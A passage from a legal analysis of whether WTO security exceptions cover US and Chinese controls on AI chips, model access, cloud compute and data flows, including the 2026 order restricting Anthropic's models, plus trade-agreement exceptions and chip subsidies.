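If China obtained a panel, the panel would probably look for a breach before considering the security exception. The panel in Russia's dispute considered the exception first, but later panels did not, despite American objections.

Article I applies to the "rules and formalities" of exporting. An H200 bound for China faces conditions that the same chip bound for Japan does not, so the breach looks straightforward. China doesn't have to identify a sale that BIS blocked, because WTO law presumes that a breach causes harm, and a member can challenge a rule as such if the rule requires officials to break the treaty.

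Jaffe is more doubtful, because no panel has applied Article I to a security export control. When Czechoslovakia complained in 1949, the United States argued that the article didn't require uniform formalities for security restrictions. Cuba's delegate thought this didn't need deciding because Article XXI overrode Article I. Jaffe also notes that the United States, the EU and Japan left Article I out when they challenged China's limits on rare earth exports, a case they won in 2014. But those limits applied to foreign buyers generally, so there was no obvious favouritism. The lack of precedent mostly shows that governments have avoided the subject.

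There is an Article XI precedent involving chips. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that Japanese companies would stop selling semiconductors abroad below cost. The Japanese government monitored prices and required export licences, which took up to three months to issue for chips going to countries other than the United States. The European Economic Community complained. In *Japan – Trade in Semi-conductors* (1988), the panel found that licensing with such delays restricted exports, contrary to Article XI.

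A presumption of refusal is surely a restriction if a three-month wait for a licence is one. In 1999 a panel on India's import licences held more generally that a licensing system by its nature restricts trade if officials can refuse a licence.

The United States could argue that, because Article XI was meant to get rid of quotas, "export licences" means only licences that share out a quota, not security licences. Jaffe thinks the Japanese case may help this argument, because the Europeans had treated Japan's licences as a kind of quota system. But the 1988 panel objected to the delays themselves. The January 2026 policy also contains something very like a quota. An exporter must certify that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia ships 800,000 H200s to American customers, it may ship at most 400,000 to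 China and Macau.

The other reply relies on a 2012 panel ruling about China's exports of raw materials. The panel accepted that a licence does not breach Article XI if it carries out a measure allowed by another provision, such as the security exception in Article XXI, and adds no restriction of its own. This would help the United States only if that exception covers the controls.

The WTO's guidance also suggests that the controls breach Article XI. Since 2012, members have had to report all quantitative restrictions and name the rule that justifies each one. The guidance lists Article XXI among the possible justifications, which would make little sense if security controls fell outside Article XI. So the United States would very probably need the Article XXI exception.

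### Is there an emergency?

The emergency clause, Article XXI(b)(iii), is a poor fit for the chip controls. In *US – Origin Marking*, a dispute over the labeling of goods from Hong Kong, the panel required a near-breakdown in relations. It examined much the same relationship, between the United States and China, and did not find that it had deteriorated that far.

The United States could argue that its relations with China were close to collapse in the autumn of 2022. China had cut off military talks in August, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and BIS issued its first chip rule in October. But the two presidents met in Bali in November, and trade continued throughout. The argument is harder still to make for later rules when the president eases the controls after a summit.

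The panel said that an emergency need not involve defence or military interests. As Jaffe points out, this does not mean that a military concern is enough to create one. The United States lost the steel dispute even though it cited the general needs of its armed forces and critical infrastructure.

### Do commercial chips supply an army?

The United States would do better under Article XXI(b)(ii), the clause on military supplies. The Hong Kong panel observed that this clause does not specify how grave the situation must be. Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, consider it the proper framework for peacetime export controls. But the United States would have to invoke the clause specifically. In the Hong Kong dispute, it cited Article XXI as a whole until the panel made it choose a clause.

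AI chips are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For goods other than arms, the clause covers only trade that is directly or indirectly "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". Svetlicinii and Su say this wording sets a "purpose test", under which a state relying on the clause must prove that the trade is for military use.

The legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, whose 2021 article Jaffe draws on, proposed three factors: how likely the item is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive and widely used it is, and whether the invoking country faces military tension. Ikeda thought that chips built to military specifications might count as implements of war, but that ordinary commercial chips, even very good ones, would not. For commercial chips, a panel would therefore have to ask whether a military establishment is likely to get them.

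Two of these factors favour the United States. Tension over Taiwan is real, and there is evidence that chips reach the Chinese military. Jaffe cites a January 2024 Reuters investigation that found Chinese military bodies had acquired Nvidia chips despite the ban. The evidence on sensitivity and use is mixed, because powerful AI chips can help an army analyse intelligence or design weapons, but most of them run ordinary commercial services.

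China could make a good argument from the word "purpose". When Nvidia sells chips to Tencent, a Chinese internet company, Nvidia wants the money and Tencent wants to run its games, messaging and cloud services. If an army officer later obtains some of the chips through a middleman, the middleman was trading to supply the army, but Nvidia and Tencent were not. On this reading, the clause would allow the United States to block sales to the middleman but not to the whole country. China could add that the United States already has a narrower tool, its list of military buyers.

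Czechoslovakia made a similar argument in 1949. An American official had said that the licences were meant to limit goods that would add to "military potential". Czechoslovakia replied that the treaty mentions only a "military establishment", which is much narrower, and that practically everything could contribute to a country's potential for war. American officials now talk about China's "military modernization", which raises the same difficulty.

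The United States can answer that the clause also includes the word "indirectly", and that it requires only that the government's *action* relate to military trade, not that the action leave all other trade alone. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 chips sold to Chinese companies would end up with the army, and that nobody could tell in advance which 20. A ban on all 1,000 would still relate to those 20, and the United States would judge for itself whether so wide a ban was necessary. Huang's evidence to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), supports the idea that sellers cannot separate the two groups. He said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

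The American reading fits the words better, but it has no obvious limit, since an army also gets some share of a country's flour and lorries. A panel that accepted the argument for chips could use Ikeda's second factor to limit it. Under that factor, the more an item adds to military power, the smaller the share that needs to reach the army before a general ban is justified. A ban on AI chips would therefore be justified at a much smaller military share than a ban on flour.

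This reasoning supports controls on the most powerful chips better than it supports the other controls. A chipmaking machine has a less direct link to military use, because someone must first use it to make chips, and those chips must then reach the army. If the factory mainly makes processors for phones and cars, that link is weak. The foreign direct product rule raises another problem, since it restricts sales by companies in countries that may not share the American view of the threat. Jaffe leaves open whether such extraterritorial effects are legal.

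Proof would be difficult in any case, because the United States could rely on Article XXI(a) to keep its intelligence on military purchases secret. Svetlicinii and Su worry that this secrecy, together with the discretion the exception already gives governments, would force panels to accept weak evidence and so allow protectionism.

American officials have also given reasons that fit the clause badly. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called leadership in computing a "national security imperative", and the January 2026 policy refers to the need to maintain "technological superiority". A panel might well accept technological leadership as an essential security interest, since panels have been generous about what counts as one. But (b)(ii) is about supplying a military establishment, and keeping a rival behind in technology need not involve its military.

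Jaffe concludes that the exception's availability is between "likely and a close call", and that China's case as a whole is a close call. That seems about right for the controls taken together. The United States would probably win under (b)(ii) for the most advanced chips. It would have more trouble defending the controls on chipmaking machines, and more still if it relied only on the emergency clause.

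### Selling what it calls a threat

Even if a clause applies, the panels' test requires the measure to have a plausible link to the security interest and the state to act in good faith. The H200 sales make this test harder for the United States to meet, because it is charging for access to a product it had called dangerous.

The government collects the money through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS offers the easier review only for exports from the United States, and a US laboratory must first test samples of the chips. The chips therefore have to enter the United States to qualify. Since 15 January 2026, certain advanced chips have faced a 25% tariff if they are not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Importers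 can't claim the money back when they re-export the chips, according to EY (2026).

Formally, this is an import tariff, not a share of revenue, and the proclamation that created it doesn't mention the export licences. But Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the tariff and the licensing policy cover some of the same chips, and that the government's fact sheet names the H200. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxes the chips when they are imported.

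China could argue that the payment shows the controls serve an economic purpose rather than a security one. Giving the US Treasury a quarter of a chip's value does not make the chip less useful to an army. Trump said that the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and "benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Several licensing conditions also protect American customers. For example, an exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order.

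The list of approved buyers also puts the United States in a difficult position. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for the online retailer Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military, though some approved buyers were added only after they got their licences (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). Even so, if these companies do supply the military, the government has approved the trade it says it must prevent, and if they don't, their place on the list is poor evidence that chips sold to them would reach the military.

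The United States has a reasonable defence. Applicants must certify that the sale complies with the rules on military buyers and uses, and customers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The government may also think that an older chip has become less dangerous now that American companies have something better. Article XXI does not require a state to block every risky sale in order to block some. A commercial motive also does not rule out a security motive, as Russia's case showed.

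The legal test is also easy to meet. Unlike Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, keeping powerful chips from China serves the stated aim, because it makes them harder for the Chinese army to get. The payment would therefore probably not defeat the controls on Blackwell and other chips that remain off limits. It would do more to weaken a defense of the remaining limits on the H200, because the United States would have to explain why the H200 sales it allows are safe and the ones it refuses are not.

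China's complaint is that the United States keeps chips from Chinese buyers, but in late 2026 Chinese officials were themselves holding up the import of hundreds of thousands of chips. Import restrictions can breach Article XI as well as export restrictions, so China might need the security exception too.

### China's controls and the same clause

China also restricts exports that other countries need to make chips. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced wider restrictions on critical minerals, including rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. It later suspended the October restrictions until November 2026, according to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors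 and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*.

A ban on gallium sales that applies only to the United States has the same legal problems as a ban on AI chip sales that applies only to China. It discriminates between buyers and restricts exports, so China needs an exception. In the rare earths case, China defended its export quotas under Article XX as a way to conserve natural resources, and lost. Article XXI would serve it better because it has no ban on discrimination.

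China would probably have to use the clause on military supplies, for the same reason as the United States. China described the banned materials as having potential military applications, which is easy to show for some of them, since manufacturers use antimony in ammunition and gallium in military radar. But most buyers are civilian, and China would have to persuade a panel that the word "indirectly" in the clause covers sales to them. The United States could respond with any arguments China had made in court against the American chip controls.

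China would also have trouble showing good faith, because it introduced the 2024 ban in open retaliation for the American controls. A government that restricts exports to punish a trade measure, and might lift the restriction in return for a concession, is not obviously protecting itself from a military threat. Both governments have relaxed controls in exchange for concessions. In September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by businesses on the list. It then agreed to suspend that extension for a year, and in exchange China eased its controls on minerals.

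A smaller dispute between South Korea and Japan followed a similar course. In July 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and screens. It stopped allowing bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, and required a separate application for each contract. Relations were already bad because South Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate people whom Japan had forced to work during the Second World War. Many South Koreans saw the new rules as retaliation, but Japan said it was worried about weaknesses in South Korea's export controls.

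South Korea took the case to the WTO as DS590, and it too relied on Articles I and XI. Japan's measure was much milder than the American chip controls, since it slowed exports but carried no presumption that officials would refuse them. That makes it more like the Japanese licensing that the panel condemned in 1988. Japan never set out its defence in writing, but its trade minister told reporters that the measure complied with WTO rules. Because both countries were American allies, Japan would have struggled to show an emergency in its relations with South Korea, so it too might have needed the clause on military supplies. It could also have tried Article XXI(c), on the ground that a 2004 Security Council resolution requires states to control materials for weapons of mass destruction.

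South Korea withdrew the complaint in March 2023, as the two governments were repairing their relations, so no panel ruled on it. A study that Jaffe cites found that the controls had sharply reduced trade in the chemicals between Japan and South Korea, while both countries traded more with the United States. South Korea also exported more chipmaking equipment to China, which suggests that some of its companies moved production there.

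This may be why China has not insisted on a panel in DS615, its WTO case against the controls. It could have had one years ago, because the United States can block only the first request. But China probably sees little to gain from a ruling. If it won, the United States would appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and keep its controls. Other countries could also cite the ruling against China's own controls on minerals. If China lost, it would have helped establish that a government can cut off commercial technology whenever some of it might reach an army. The mineral controls have also achieved more than the case, since the United States suspended the ownership rule in return for minerals but has conceded nothing at the WTO.

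## Do the exceptions cover cloud computing, AI models and data?

Trade law applies easily to AI chips because they are physical goods shipped across borders. But a Chinese company can use chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre or paying an American company for answers from a finished model running in Virginia. Both are services, so they fall under the GATS, the WTO's agreement on services, which binds governments much more loosely than the GATT, its agreement on goods.

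Most-favoured-nation treatment applies to nearly all services. But a member's duties to admit foreign suppliers and to treat them as well as its own apply only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments. For example, a member that listed data processing but not education must admit foreign data processors but can exclude foreign universities.

Most governments wrote these schedules in the early 1990s, using a United Nations classification that predates cloud computing but includes "time-sharing services" on other people's computers. Governments still disagree about whether cloud computing is a computer service, on which many made generous commitments, or a telecommunications service, on which they were more cautious. Old commitments can still matter. Peng (2023) notes in *Digital Economy and National Security* that when the United States tried to ban the Chinese video app TikTok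 in 2020, China claimed the ban broke American commitments on advertising, entertainment and audiovisual services.

The GATS leaves a bigger gap on exports. It has no equivalent of Article XI, the GATT's ban on export restrictions, and its duties protect foreign services and suppliers but not foreign customers. Japan can complain if Brazil stops a Japanese cloud company from serving Brazilians, provided Brazil listed the sector, but Brazil has very little basis for a complaint if Japan itself stops the company from serving them. Export controls on AI services are like the Japanese ban, because they stop a country's own companies from selling abroad.

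Model weights are harder to classify. A disc that holds them is a good, but weights are rarely shipped that way, and WTO members have discussed electronic commerce since 1998 without agreeing whether a file sent over the internet is a good, a service or something else. Refusing an export licence for the file breaches Article XI if it is a good, but may not breach any WTO rule if it is a service.

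### The security exception for services

Article XIV bis of the GATS closely follows Article XXI of the GATT. It has the same opening words, the same phrase "which it considers necessary", and the same clauses on secret information, emergencies and the United Nations Charter. It also requires members to inform the WTO's services council of their security measures "to the fullest extent possible".

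The GATT and GATS exceptions differ mainly in their clauses on military supplies. The GATT clause covers traffic in arms, whoever buys them, and traffic in other goods meant to supply a military establishment. The GATS clause has no equivalent wording on arms and covers only services supplied "directly or indirectly for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment".

That omission matters for AI. Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. The clause applies if a foreign army pays for access, but a government that wants to cut off a criminal gang has to rely on another part of the article, because selling access to a gang isn't provisioning an army.

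It would then have to show an emergency, and online threats seldom look like one. Peng points out that cyber risks are routine and ubiquitous, while the 2022 steel ruling required something comparable to war. The words "taken in time of" also imply that an emergency begins and ends. Ciuriak (2024), in *Cybersecurity, National Security and Trade in the Digital Era*, similarly argues that governments now face a continuous threat, which comes more from attacks someone has prepared than from attacks already carried out. He thinks they need entirely new treaty language to deal with it.

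A government could also invoke the general exceptions in Article XIV of the GATS, which cover public morals, public order, human life and health, and the privacy of personal data. But these carry the same conditions as Article XX of the GATT, including a test of whether the measure is necessary. Peng thinks a panel might accept cybersecurity as a public morals issue, but doubts that the necessity test would work, because two hostile governments would have to show their intelligence to a trade tribunal.

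### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

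The government did not publish the letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write attack code. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

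Commerce partly relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, when a second letter let "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by the next day. Fortune (2026) put the interruption at about two weeks, though it was nearer three.

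The order was new in American law in two ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies, in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests at least some lawmakers thought Commerce lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order went beyond the statute.

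The order probably violated far fewer WTO rules than its effects suggest. Paid access to a model that runs on someone else's computer is a service, so Article XI of the GATT doesn't apply unless a panel decides that such access is a "product". The most-favoured-nation rule wouldn't help a complainant much either, because the order treated British and Chinese citizens alike.

Foreign companies that use the model to sell their own services would have the best claim. One example would be a British company that uses software built on Fable 5 to check contracts for American clients. The order's terms cut off such a company but not its American rivals. That could breach the United States' duty to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones in the sectors it has listed, and its commitments on computer services are broad. In practice the American rivals also lost access, but only because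 Anthropic couldn't tell foreign customers from American ones.

The United States would then need an exception, and one of its own legal grounds supports using the clause on provisioning a military establishment. The letter cited a regulation on exports that might reach "military-intelligence" users in countries including China and Russia. Intelligence services that belong to an army are arguably part of a military establishment, so selling them access would count as provisioning one. But the licence requirement applied to all foreigners, wherever they were, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented for a rule of this kind.

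The United States could reuse its argument about chips, that it can't tell in advance which customers will pass their access on. That argument is strong for anonymous online accounts but weak for a British hospital or a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's office, and the second letter showed that Commerce could exempt people it trusted. Still, the security exception lets a state judge for itself how wide a measure needs to be, so the United States would probably win if a panel accepted its use of the military clause. It would probably lose if it had to rely on the general exceptions, because the complainant could point to the trusted-partner list as a less restrictive alternative.

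A panel might also doubt the government's good faith. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not explain why it had singled out one company, and that some observers suspected a link to the Pentagon's decision in February to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That suspicion is unproven, and the models' hacking abilities were real. But sincerity is hard to check when a government keeps both its order and its reasons secret.

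No WTO panel could have ruled before the order ended, because the order lasted 18 days and a complainant normally has to allow 60 days for consultations before it asks for a panel. Under WTO rules, a member that withdraws a measure also owes nothing for the harm the measure has already caused.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened American allies' cyber defences. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, treat the episode as proof that a producing state can withdraw access within days, even from allies. Among other remedies, they recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access. Such a guarantee would fill a gap, since the GATS gives foreign customers almost no guarantees. But if it included the usual security exception, the United States could still issue the same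 order and cite the exception.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The advisory opinions had left a loophole for compute as well as for software. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a third country, because Commerce did not consider the rental an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to 2009 and finds that the November rule narrows it without abandoning it. BIS put a condition on the export of the chips instead of declaring that rental is an export.

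Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to customers whose parent company is headquartered there. BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

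"Significant" means that the chips in a data centre, or a linked group of them, score more than 12 million in total on BIS's performance measure, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. The rule also applies if the data centre changes its customers later. For example, a Malaysian operator that buys chips to serve local banks needs a licence if it then rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI company.

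Another part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this licence if the exporter files reports. The rule also removed the export-control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and nobody had enforced.

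The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it. Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments already on their way get a separate 30 days, under certain conditions. Under the official text, the restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is located. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes restrictions on data centres located in embargoed countries and says the 90 days apply to companies with pending chip sales.

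Because BIS chose to control the chips, the GATT applies in full. A licence requirement restricts exports, which Article XI forbids, and requiring a licence for exports to Malaysia but not to Japan breaches Article I. The five countries could bring their own complaints, which would be harder to answer than one from China because the United States doesn't regard Singapore or Thailand as an adversary. It could argue that the emergency is in its relations with China, since the emergency clause doesn't require one with the complaining country. But the panel in the Hong Kong dispute had already looked at those relations and found no emergency, so the United States would again need Article XXI(b)(ii), the clause on military supplies.

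That clause fits the five-country licence reasonably well. If smugglers buy chips in Malaysia and some reach the Chinese army, the argument is the same as for direct sales to China. The United States would need evidence of diversion through each country, but could withhold the most sensitive parts under Article XXI(a).

The rule on rented compute needs an even broader reading of the clause, because the chip never leaves the Malaysian data centre. A Chinese company uses it to train a model, which the army may later use. BIS says that such models could help to develop weapons and run cyber-espionage. The clause covers goods traded for the purpose of supplying a military establishment, but doesn't require the goods themselves to arrive there. A panel could therefore accept that a chip supplies an army if the army gets what the chip produces. It could also decide that the drafters meant only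 goods that soldiers would use themselves, such as boots and lorries.

The GATS exception, Article XIV bis, would suit this worry much better, since it refers to services that provision a military establishment, and renting out compute is a service. But it excuses only breaches of the GATS, and the breach here is of the GATT, because BIS regulates the chip in order to control the service.

The United States has a stronger case on plausibility and good faith here than for the H200 sales. It is not charging for permission, and its exclusion of small rentals and recommender systems suggests that its real aim is to control the training of powerful models. The rule's summary weakens that case, because BIS says there that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures that include import restrictions. If the United States blocked Malaysian furniture because Malaysia enforced chip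 controls poorly, it would find it far harder to show a connection with supplies to the Chinese army.

### Laws that keep data at home

The measures discussed so far stop AI technology from leaving a country. Data localization laws do the same for the data that companies use to train and run AI. These laws require data to be stored or processed inside a country, or ban sending it to certain other countries.

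China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal information and important data within China. Peng's *Data Network as Critical Infrastructure* (2024) lists similar rules or proposals in twelve other places, including Vietnam, India, Russia, Australia and the EU.

Since September 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has also run a security review of data exports. The government relaxed it in March 2024. Infrastructure operators must still apply for review before they send any personal information abroad, with some exemptions for everyday needs such as booking a hotel. Other companies must apply if they export personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information on more than 10,000. Anyone exporting "important data" must apply, whatever the amount.

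Important data means data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked or misused it. The regulator examines why the company needs to send the data, how well the recipient will protect it, and what the law in the recipient's country allows, and it can refuse the transfer. A German carmaker that wants to use video from Chinese roads to train driving software in Munich may need to pass this review first, and it may not know in advance whether its video counts as important.

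The United States argued against such laws for years, but since April 2025 it has had its own restriction, a Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data. The rule bans or restricts deals that would give six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela), or people and companies connected with them, access to the data. It doesn't require anyone to store data in the United States.

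The thresholds are lower for more sensitive data. They start at just over 100 Americans for genomes and rise to 10,000 for health or financial records and 100,000 for ordinary identifiers. The rule bans data brokers from selling such data to a Chinese company. An American hospital group may still hire a Chinese vendor for work involving patient records, but only if it follows federal security requirements designed to keep the data out of the vendor's reach. The government adopted the rule partly because it feared that rivals would use AI to search bulk data for people to blackmail or spy on, and would use the data to build better AI.

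These two systems raise issues under different parts of the GATS. China's review applies to exports to every country, so on its face it doesn't discriminate among them. But it burdens foreign companies that process data abroad more than Chinese companies that process it at home. If China has listed the service, the review could breach its duties on market access and equal treatment. The WTO's Appellate Body held in 2005 that an American ban on remote gambling amounted to a quota of zero on a service the United States had listed. A refusal to let data leave the country can similarly make a remote service impossible to supply.

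The American rule openly discriminates by country, since the hospital group can hire an Indian vendor freely but a Chinese one only under conditions. Most-favoured-nation rules forbid this even in sectors the United States never listed, unless the country reserved an exemption when it joined.

Both governments would have difficulty relying on Article XIV bis. The hospital's vendor works for the hospital, so the United States could call its work military provisioning only by showing that the Chinese army was likely to get the records through it. China would face the same problem with its road video. Each could try the general exceptions instead, since these mention privacy and public order, but it would have to prove that local storage is necessary. Peng observes that spreading data over several countries often makes more technical sense for security than keeping it all in one, which would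 make necessity harder to prove.

### What the newer treaties allow

The GATS has no explicit rules on data flows, so governments have added them to regional agreements. These agreements typically bar members from requiring companies to use local computers as a condition of doing business, and from blocking cross-border data transfers. A public policy exception permits restrictions that serve a "legitimate public policy objective". Under this exception a tribunal can usually check whether a restriction is broader than necessary, while a security exception leaves that judgement to the state.

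The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact among Pacific countries that Britain has since joined, has both kinds of exception. Suppose a member makes hospitals keep patient records on domestic servers because it fears foreign spying. Under Article 14.13, a complainant can argue that encryption would protect the records just as well, and if a tribunal agrees, the member loses under that article. But the member can also invoke Article 29.2, the security exception for the whole agreement. This exception copies the self-judging words of Article XXI but omits the list of circumstances, so a tribunal would not check for a war, emergency or military customer. It could perhaps review little more than whether the member was acting in good faith.

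A government that fails the strict test can therefore fall back on the loose one. The strict test still matters, because many data laws are about privacy or consumer protection, and a government that calls all of them security measures will annoy its partners and may not be believed. For AI, though, the loose test is the important one, because governments already describe data, compute and models as security issues.

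The USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, is stricter on data storage, because its ban on making companies store data locally has no public policy exception of its own, though its clause on data transfers does. Its security exception is equally loose, with no list of the circumstances in which a country can use it. The United States might need that exception to defend the Justice Department's rule, because the rule also restricts data brokers' sales to buyers in friendly countries. For example, a Mexican company that buys Americans' location data in bulk must promise not to resell it to a country of concern.

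The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which links China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the countries of South-East Asia, has a footnote that lets the member imposing a measure decide whether it is necessary, even under the public policy exception. Under the security exception to the storage rule, other members "shall not" dispute a member's security measures. RCEP's general security exception, Article 17.13, does have a list, but Peng notes that protecting critical public infrastructure is a separate item on it, so a member can protect its communications networks without showing any emergency.

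| Agreement | Public policy exception for local storage | Security exception | Can another member sue over data rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Yes, if the measure is no broader than required and not disguised protection | Self-judging, with no list of circumstances | Yes |
| USMCA | None in the storage clause, though the agreement's general exceptions apply | Self-judging, with no list | Yes |
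| RCEP | Yes, and the member decides what is necessary | Self-judging, and other members may not dispute it | No, the whole e-commerce chapter is outside dispute settlement |
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (Chile, New Zealand, Singapore and later South Korea) | Yes, on CPTPP lines | Self-judging, with no list | No, not over data transfers or storage |
| WTO e-commerce text | No rule on storage, so no exception needed | Borrows GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV bis | Unclear while members dispute the text's status |

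The WTO e-commerce text covers the least because its negotiators removed the hardest subjects. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for rules on data flows and local storage, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies at home. The July 2024 text deals with matters such as electronic signatures and customs duties on digital transmissions, and it has an exception for privacy laws, including those that limit data transfers. Its place in the WTO is uncertain because some members outside the deal have questioned its standing. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States and Brazil did so in July 2026, while Singapore and China defended the participants' interim arrangements.

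No agreement with real rules on data flows binds both the United States and China. China belongs to RCEP, under which other members cannot bring a dispute against it over data, and it applied to join the CPTPP in 2021 but has not been admitted. The United States belongs to the USMCA and left the CPTPP's predecessor in 2017. Only the GATS applies between the two countries. Their freedom to restrict data therefore comes less from broad security exceptions than from having made no commitment to each other that the restrictions would break.

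For the looser clauses, Peng proposes agreeing on what counts as critical infrastructure and treating security claims about anything else with more suspicion. This would help a tribunal judge a case about a power grid or a mobile network. It would help less with AI, because governments would first have to agree on whether a large data centre, or a model that hospitals and banks rely on, is critical infrastructure. A government that wanted to restrict either one would have a strong reason to say that it is.

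### Cooperation beyond exceptions

*International Trade Law in the Age of Data Securitization* (*Journal of World Trade*, 2026) casts doubt on whether better drafting can solve the problem. It traces "securitization", the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures, through national rules on personal and non-personal data. It also compares the public policy and security exceptions in trade agreements and finds limits in both. The more freedom a clause gives states to protect their security, the less predictable trade becomes, so redrafting changes who bears the burden of this trade-off without removing it.

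The study proposes that governments cooperate on the fears behind the restrictions. It recommends that they be more open about their data rules, make sure their own access to privately held data is legitimate and effective, and work towards a shared understanding of which security concerns about data are reasonable.

The proposal on government access seems the most promising, because most of these laws are about such access. The United States restricts data deals with China largely because Chinese authorities can make companies hand data over. The EU's highest court had a similar concern about the United States in 2020, when it struck down an arrangement for sending personal data there because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The United States responded in 2022 with new limits on its intelligence agencies and a special court to hear complaints. The EU approved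 a new arrangement in 2023, without either side having to invoke a security exception or win a trade dispute.

But the EU and the United States are allies, and each could partly check the other's promises through published laws and independent judges. The United States would find it much harder to check a Chinese promise to limit the state's access to data, and China might not believe an American one either.

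Openness about the rules requires less trust. In August 2024 the EU and China set up regular talks on China's controls over exports of non-personal data, after European companies complained that they couldn't tell which data counted as important. If the talks produce clear lists, the carmaker with its road video will at least know whether it has to apply, and China will keep its full power to refuse.

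## Do the exceptions protect subsidies for chips and data centres?

Governments also compete in AI by paying companies to build chip factories and data centres at home. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for chip making in the United States. Governments worldwide had spent or promised about $380 billion by 2024, according to *Chip Security* (Kim 2025). American officials defend the US subsidies on national security grounds. But most of this spending doesn't need a security exception, because trade law is much less strict about subsidies than about export bans.

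### What the subsidies agreement forbids

The WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM Agreement) sets the rules. Under it, a government gives a subsidy when it makes a financial contribution that leaves the recipient better off than the market would have. The contribution can be a grant, a cheap loan, a purchase of shares or a tax that the government chooses not to collect. The agreement restricts a subsidy only if it is "specific", meaning that it favours certain companies, industries or regions. The restrictions therefore cover a tax cut for chip makers but not one for every company in the country.

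The agreement bans two kinds of subsidy outright: those that depend on exporting, and those that depend on using domestic goods instead of imports. If Brazil pays a carmaker $500 for each car it exports, or pays it only for cars made with Brazilian steel, other members can demand that Brazil withdraw the subsidy, and they don't have to show that it hurt them.

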